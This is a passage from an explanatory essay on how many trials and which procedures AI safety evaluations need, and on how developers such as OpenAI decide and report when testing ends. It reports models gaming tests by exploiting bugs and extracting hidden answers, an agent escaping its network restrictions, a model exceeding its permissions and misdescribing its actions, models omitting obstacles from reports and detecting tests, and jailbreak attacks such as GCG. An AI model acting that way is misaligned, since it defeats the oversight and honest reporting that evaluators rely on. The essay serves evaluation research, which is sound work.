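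Wan and colleagues treat their human labels as one reasonable reference rather than the truth, because a single person applied a single definition. Under that definition, a fake news answer counted as a failure only if it could plausibly cause harm, while a weapons answer counted whenever the model complied, even if the instructions wouldn't work. A developer worried about a model's willingness to help would count more answers as failures than one worried about the damage the answers could do. Collecting more answers would not settle which definition to use.

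### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon shows how much scoring can affect a result. In some runs the model cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

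| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The second estimate lies well outside the first one's interval because that interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of changing the rule. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative.

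Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Running the same tasks again would produce more cheating without settling how to score it. METR could learn more by closing the loopholes or by changing the instructions, which it believes can affect how often models cheat.

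METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable when the main test fails, but the conclusion then depends on those other sources, and a report should make this clear.

### Test prompts and real use

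Even with perfect scoring, a test measures the failure rate only for the kind of prompts it uses. Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same results, 0.19 and 0.055.

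As one would expect, requests for help with crimes resemble each other more than they resemble everyday questions. The comparison shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't show whether the model fails more or less often in ordinary use. Kaur also concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly redundant range of attacks. The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because on another of the paper's measures the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from ordinary use.

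The more important argument needs no measurements. If some kind of query never appears in the test, the model could fail on it every time and still produce a clean run of any length. To say anything about real use, the developer has to assume something about the queries that the test leaves out. Suppose a share $w$ of real queries is of kinds missing from the test, and the test is a fair sample of the rest. If $U$ is the upper bound from the test, the failure rate in use is at most

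$$(1-w)\,U+w.$$

With a clean run on 520 prompts and $w$ = 2%, this is about 2.6%. Bringing it below 2% requires better coverage or evidence about how the model handles the missing queries, no matter how many more trials of the same kind are run.

None of this shows how well the benchmarks represent real attackers. As Kaur acknowledges, a benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur would prioritize building one over enlarging the existing benchmarks. Developers could make the comparison privately using their records of attacks on their own earlier models, though attackers may change their methods for a new model.

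### When a larger budget reverses the finding

A test can also give the same wrong result every time because the model lacks the resources to succeed. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

If testers had limited each run to 10 million tokens, they could have run the attack 300 times, seen no successes and reported a 95% upper bound of 1% on the success rate. More runs with the same limit would have confirmed that finding. Yet Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts, described earlier, came from runs of up to 100 million tokens. Those ten longer runs are more informative and would use up to one billion tokens in total, compared with up to three billion for the 300 short ones.

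Token limits affect results beyond that one simulation. According to The Decoder, institute researchers found that models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks needed 50 million. On software engineering tasks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and another evaluator, Irregular, also concludes that testers need large budgets to see what recent models can do. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it hides the abilities likely to worry a developer most.

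A missing tool has the same effect as a low budget. Small details of the set-up can also matter. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 with several versions of the software that a careful researcher might have used. They varied the format of the conversation, the numerical precision of the model and the characters allowed in the attack. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% when they left out the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

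A finding from a low-budget test can be correct if it states the budget. A developer might reasonably claim that a model can't complete the attack within 10 million tokens, and this could be enough if likely attackers can't afford more. The claim becomes an error when the developer leaves out the token limit and reports that the model can't complete the attack.

### When to vary the procedure

A short pilot can show whether a test needs more trials or a different procedure. Testers can score the same few hundred answers with a second judge and a reworded policy, have people read the cases where the judges disagree, and run a few of the hardest tasks with ten times the budget. If any reasonable change reverses the verdict, testers should resolve the discrepancy before running more trials. If the verdict stays the same but the confidence interval still includes the limit, more trials are the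 better use of money.

Large differences often remain when the scoring method changes. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits a model internally to switch off its refusals. Under all eight scoring methods, its success rate was far higher than GCG's, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Similarly, if a model fails 60% of the time and the limit is 1%, the developer can tell that it exceeds the limit without a better judge.

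When several procedures seem equally good, testers can divide the trials among them. If the procedures' rates vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and testers split $n$ trials equally among $k$ of them, the average squared error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

If the rate is 2.7% and $\sigma$ is one percentage point, 10,000 trials give a typical error of 1.01 points with one procedure and 0.36 points with ten procedures of 1,000 trials each. A million trials with one procedure would still leave an error of 1.00 points.

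Averaging results across procedures reduces error only if the procedures err in different directions. If ten judges all miss the same kind of unsafe answer, their average will understate the rate of unsafe answers, so the pilot should include human readers. Testers should not average across token budgets or tools, because a model that succeeds with 100 million tokens has the ability even if it fails with 10 million. They should report the strongest verified result and the conditions that produced it. If the strongest set-up finds nothing, a positive control can show whether that set-up would have detected the ability.

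## How evaluators set and report the end of testing

Outsiders can check a developer's decision to end testing only if the developer publishes the rule it followed and enough detail about the tests for them to apply the rule themselves.

### OpenAI's rule for ruling a capability out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs the company's tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

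OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have the capability being tested. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also conclude that the model has the capability, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

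OpenAI fixes the score in advance but not the amount of testing. Its framework's rules for capability tests don't specify a number of trials, a testing period or a confidence level. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but sets no figure for either.

Suppose the indicative threshold is 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55%. The model will score below the threshold about 13% of the time, but only 2% of the time if the test has 400 tasks. Testers could rule out a success rate of 50% with 95% confidence only if the model solved no more than 41 of the 100 tasks, but under the framework a score of 49 could be enough.

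OpenAI deals more fully with systematic error. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework suggests working around this or using a cautious upper estimate of its ability. The group must judge how much margin all this adds to a score of 49.

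The framework also lists cases that call for new tests, including every new frontier model meant for release, a major advance in an AI agent (even one used only inside the company), and a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. OpenAI also reassesses its tests when better ways to draw out a model's abilities appear. The framework mentions periodic deep dives but sets no interval for them.

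In August 2026, OpenAI applied these rules cautiously to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that additional evaluations had confirmed that Astra met the threshold. More testing had changed the finding from "possible" to "met", but OpenAI had taken precautions before it had that result.

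The framework may be out of date. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way by August 2026. But in late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain what Critical meant, so OpenAI's models seem to have reached Critical before the update.

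OpenAI has since added other checks. In November, it described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use.

### Government guidance and other developers

The main US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the small research group tairc, summarises several of its documents. NIST warns that the quality of red-team findings depends on the team's expertise, and that the findings need further analysis before anyone bases a decision on them. In a pilot programme, it separated fixed-prompt tests, red-teaming, and field tests meant to resemble ordinary use. Fifty-one red-teamers took part between December 2024 and January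 2025. NIST stated that their work was not designed to imitate real use.

tairc also draws on NIST's 2008 guide to testing computer security, which has a template for agreeing the scope, schedule, permissions and reporting of a test before it starts. The essay recommends a similar document for AI red-teaming, with conditions for halting the exercise and the name of the person who can halt it. This is a different kind of stopping rule from the statistical ones, and it matters because testing can itself do harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that got round its network restrictions during a training run in September 2026 and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Anthropic has suspended some tests for a related reason. According to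 Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the company temporarily halted part of the testing that gave its models internet access.

Developers also have legal duties in California and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so its own thresholds remain central to the decision to stop testing.

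Kaur compared METR's evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute's programme and Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy with three requirements for a sound safety finding: enough trials, prompts that represent real use, and safe behaviour that carries over to new kinds of prompt. All three addressed the third requirement more directly than the other two. Kaur attributes this to a lack of field-wide standards.

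### What developers disclose, and what they could

Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures suggests that developers often leave out even basic counts of failures and trials. The disclosures dated from 2023 to May 2025 and covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Across all nine, only one result gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the disclosures described how the trials depended on one another. Kaur has yet to publish the full audit, and newer disclosures may be better.

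To fill these gaps, Kaur proposes a template that developers would complete for each model and each category of harm. The table below fills in the template's main fields for the invented test discussed earlier, which used 500 prompts in 20 families.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Instructions for explosives, requested by a novice |
| Procedure and unit of trial | Fixed list of prompts; one prompt is one trial |
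| Trials, failures, answers per prompt | 500, 0, 1 |
| Intra-cluster correlation | 0.1, measured on an earlier model |
| Effective sample size | 147 |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 0.60% |
| Upper bound adjusted for families | 1.2% |
| Failure rate of an unsafe model, and of an acceptable one | 1% and 0.5% |
| Likelihood ratio required | 0.1 (an unsafe release costs ten times as much as a delay; even prior odds) |
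| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.08 |

This table shows that the test is too small to support a claim about failures that happen once in 1,000 trials. In the template, the developer also states the strongest claim that the result supports. With these entries, that claim would be a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe.

That claim would be wrong, because the template's formula for the likelihood ratio assumes independent trials. Under the beta-binomial model for families, the probability of a clean run is 8% at a failure rate of 1% and 29% at a rate of 0.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.29, which is enough to halve the odds but well short of the requirement. Kaur asks for an upper bound that allows for families, and the template should require a likelihood ratio that does too.

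Other fields cover the difference between test prompts and real use, whether results hold when testers reword the prompts, and how well the model resists attacks not in the original test. Developers must also say whether they suspect the failure rate is too low for any feasible number of trials without a failure to be informative. If so, they should name the other evidence they rely on.

The template has no field for the stopping rule, the judge's error rates or the computing budget for each run. All three can reverse a finding, as earlier examples showed, so a developer should report them alongside Kaur's fields. It should also state the exact version of the model and its tools, which tairc recommends recording. Some of this takes little work; for example, the software that runs optstop already logs every trial the program cancels.

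### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was also less likely to leave a difficult task unfinished, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

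The tests changed the release plan, but the public learned little about how much testing preceded the decision. The accounts by Rai, Mint and Digital Trends describe the kinds of failure but do not give the number of trials, the failure rate or the limit that the model missed. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Those words suggest a narrow miss, and the number of trials matters most when a result is close to the limit. Suppose the limit for unauthorised actions were 2% of runs and the model exceeded its permission in 3%. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% would exceed its permission in 12 or more of 400 runs about 11% of the time, but would almost never do so in 120 or more of 4,000. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had overwhelming evidence or a result that another batch of runs could have reversed.

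This uncertainty is a smaller problem when the developer holds a model back. A company that requires evidence of safety can reasonably delay a release after an unclear result, since it loses mainly time, but it needs stronger evidence to release the next version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, "nearly two months" after it cancelled GPT-6.1. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found it less frequent or less serious this time, but to check that judgement, a reader needs to know the limit for acceptable behaviour as well as how the two models compare.

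The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested. If it could, running the same tests for longer would have added less reassurance than for the older model.

Testing several versions also raises the chance that an unacceptable one passes. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable models, and a developer submits three unacceptable versions in turn, the chance that at least one passes is about 14%. A report on the version that passed should therefore say how many came before it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. An outside body would need the counts and the limit to make such a decision.

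### Fixed rules and room for surprises

The main reason to fix the rules in advance is the developer's incentives. A company that wants to release a model can stop after a good run, redefine a failure as a borderline answer, or dismiss an unfavorable test as badly designed. Kaur therefore wants developers to register the categories of harm, the failure rates they intend to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before they decide on release. Medicine adopted similar requirements after drugs that had seemed safe in small trials caused serious harm. Kaur's example is thalidomide, which caused birth defects.

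tairc adds that the testers should know which decision the results will inform and who will make it. Otherwise they may produce an alarming report that nobody has to act on.

A fixed plan covers only the failures that the testers anticipated. Someone planning a test of GPT-4o's answers to harmful requests might not have thought to check whether it would imitate the user's voice. Red-teamers need to be able to abandon the plan when they see something odd, and to spend their remaining time on it if necessary. Fixed prompts also become less useful as developers train on them and models learn to recognise them.

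The two positions conflict less than they seem to. tairc suggests fixing the purpose, the system under test, the permissions and the standard of evidence, while leaving testers free to choose their attacks. That makes discoveries easier to interpret, but even a well-documented free search doesn't produce a failure rate.

The Preparedness Framework also mixes rules with judgement. The Safety Advisory Group uses indicative thresholds to inform its decision, but it considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group can therefore act on a surprise that no automated test covered, but it can also discount a bad score. A safer arrangement would let an unexpected discovery delay a release at any time, but would not let an argument made after the results turn a failed test into a pass.

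### Exploration followed by confirmation

Developers can get the benefits of both approaches by testing in two stages. Red-teamers first search freely, then the developer turns what they found into a test with fixed rules and runs it on new cases. According to tairc, OpenAI's paper on external red-teaming recommends turning useful discoveries into tests that the company can repeat as its systems change.

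Suppose red-teamers tell an agent to tidy a folder, and in 6 of 40 attempts it deletes files elsewhere on the computer. This proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how often it would happen in use. The developer retrains the agent to fix the problem.

Before running more trials, the developer writes down what counts as a failure, how it will generate new scenarios, which version it will test, and what it will do if the agent fails. It also decides how many trials to run, and the original 40 attempts can't count toward that total.

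If the limit is 1%, the developer could choose any of the plans below. As long as the trials are independent, an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing under each plan.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 0.2% failure rate passes | Chance that it passes ten such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 24% |
| 1,050 | 5 | 98% | 81% |

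The last column matters because a good red team will find more than one problem. If it finds ten, and the developer requires the agent to pass a separate test for each, an agent well within the limit on all ten will still usually fail at least one of the shorter tests. The developer would then be tempted to excuse the failure as bad luck. Developers can avoid this by choosing the longer tests at the start, which takes 10,500 trials in total, compared with 2,990 for the shortest plan.

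The second stage can confirm that a repair works, but the developer still needs a random sample of expected use to check for kinds of failure that aren't on the list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar check, which forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment based on the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. If either set of trials reveals a serious new failure, the red team should start exploring again.

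Readers also need to know which stage of testing each result came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to assess each capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". This division is helpful if the company makes it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the company could move an unwelcome result into the informational group.

Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep test prompts private, so that developers can't train on them, and check a test's design as well as its results. For the agent that deletes files, an outside evaluator could approve the test plan before the first trial, generate the scenarios, and withhold them until the developer submits its final version.
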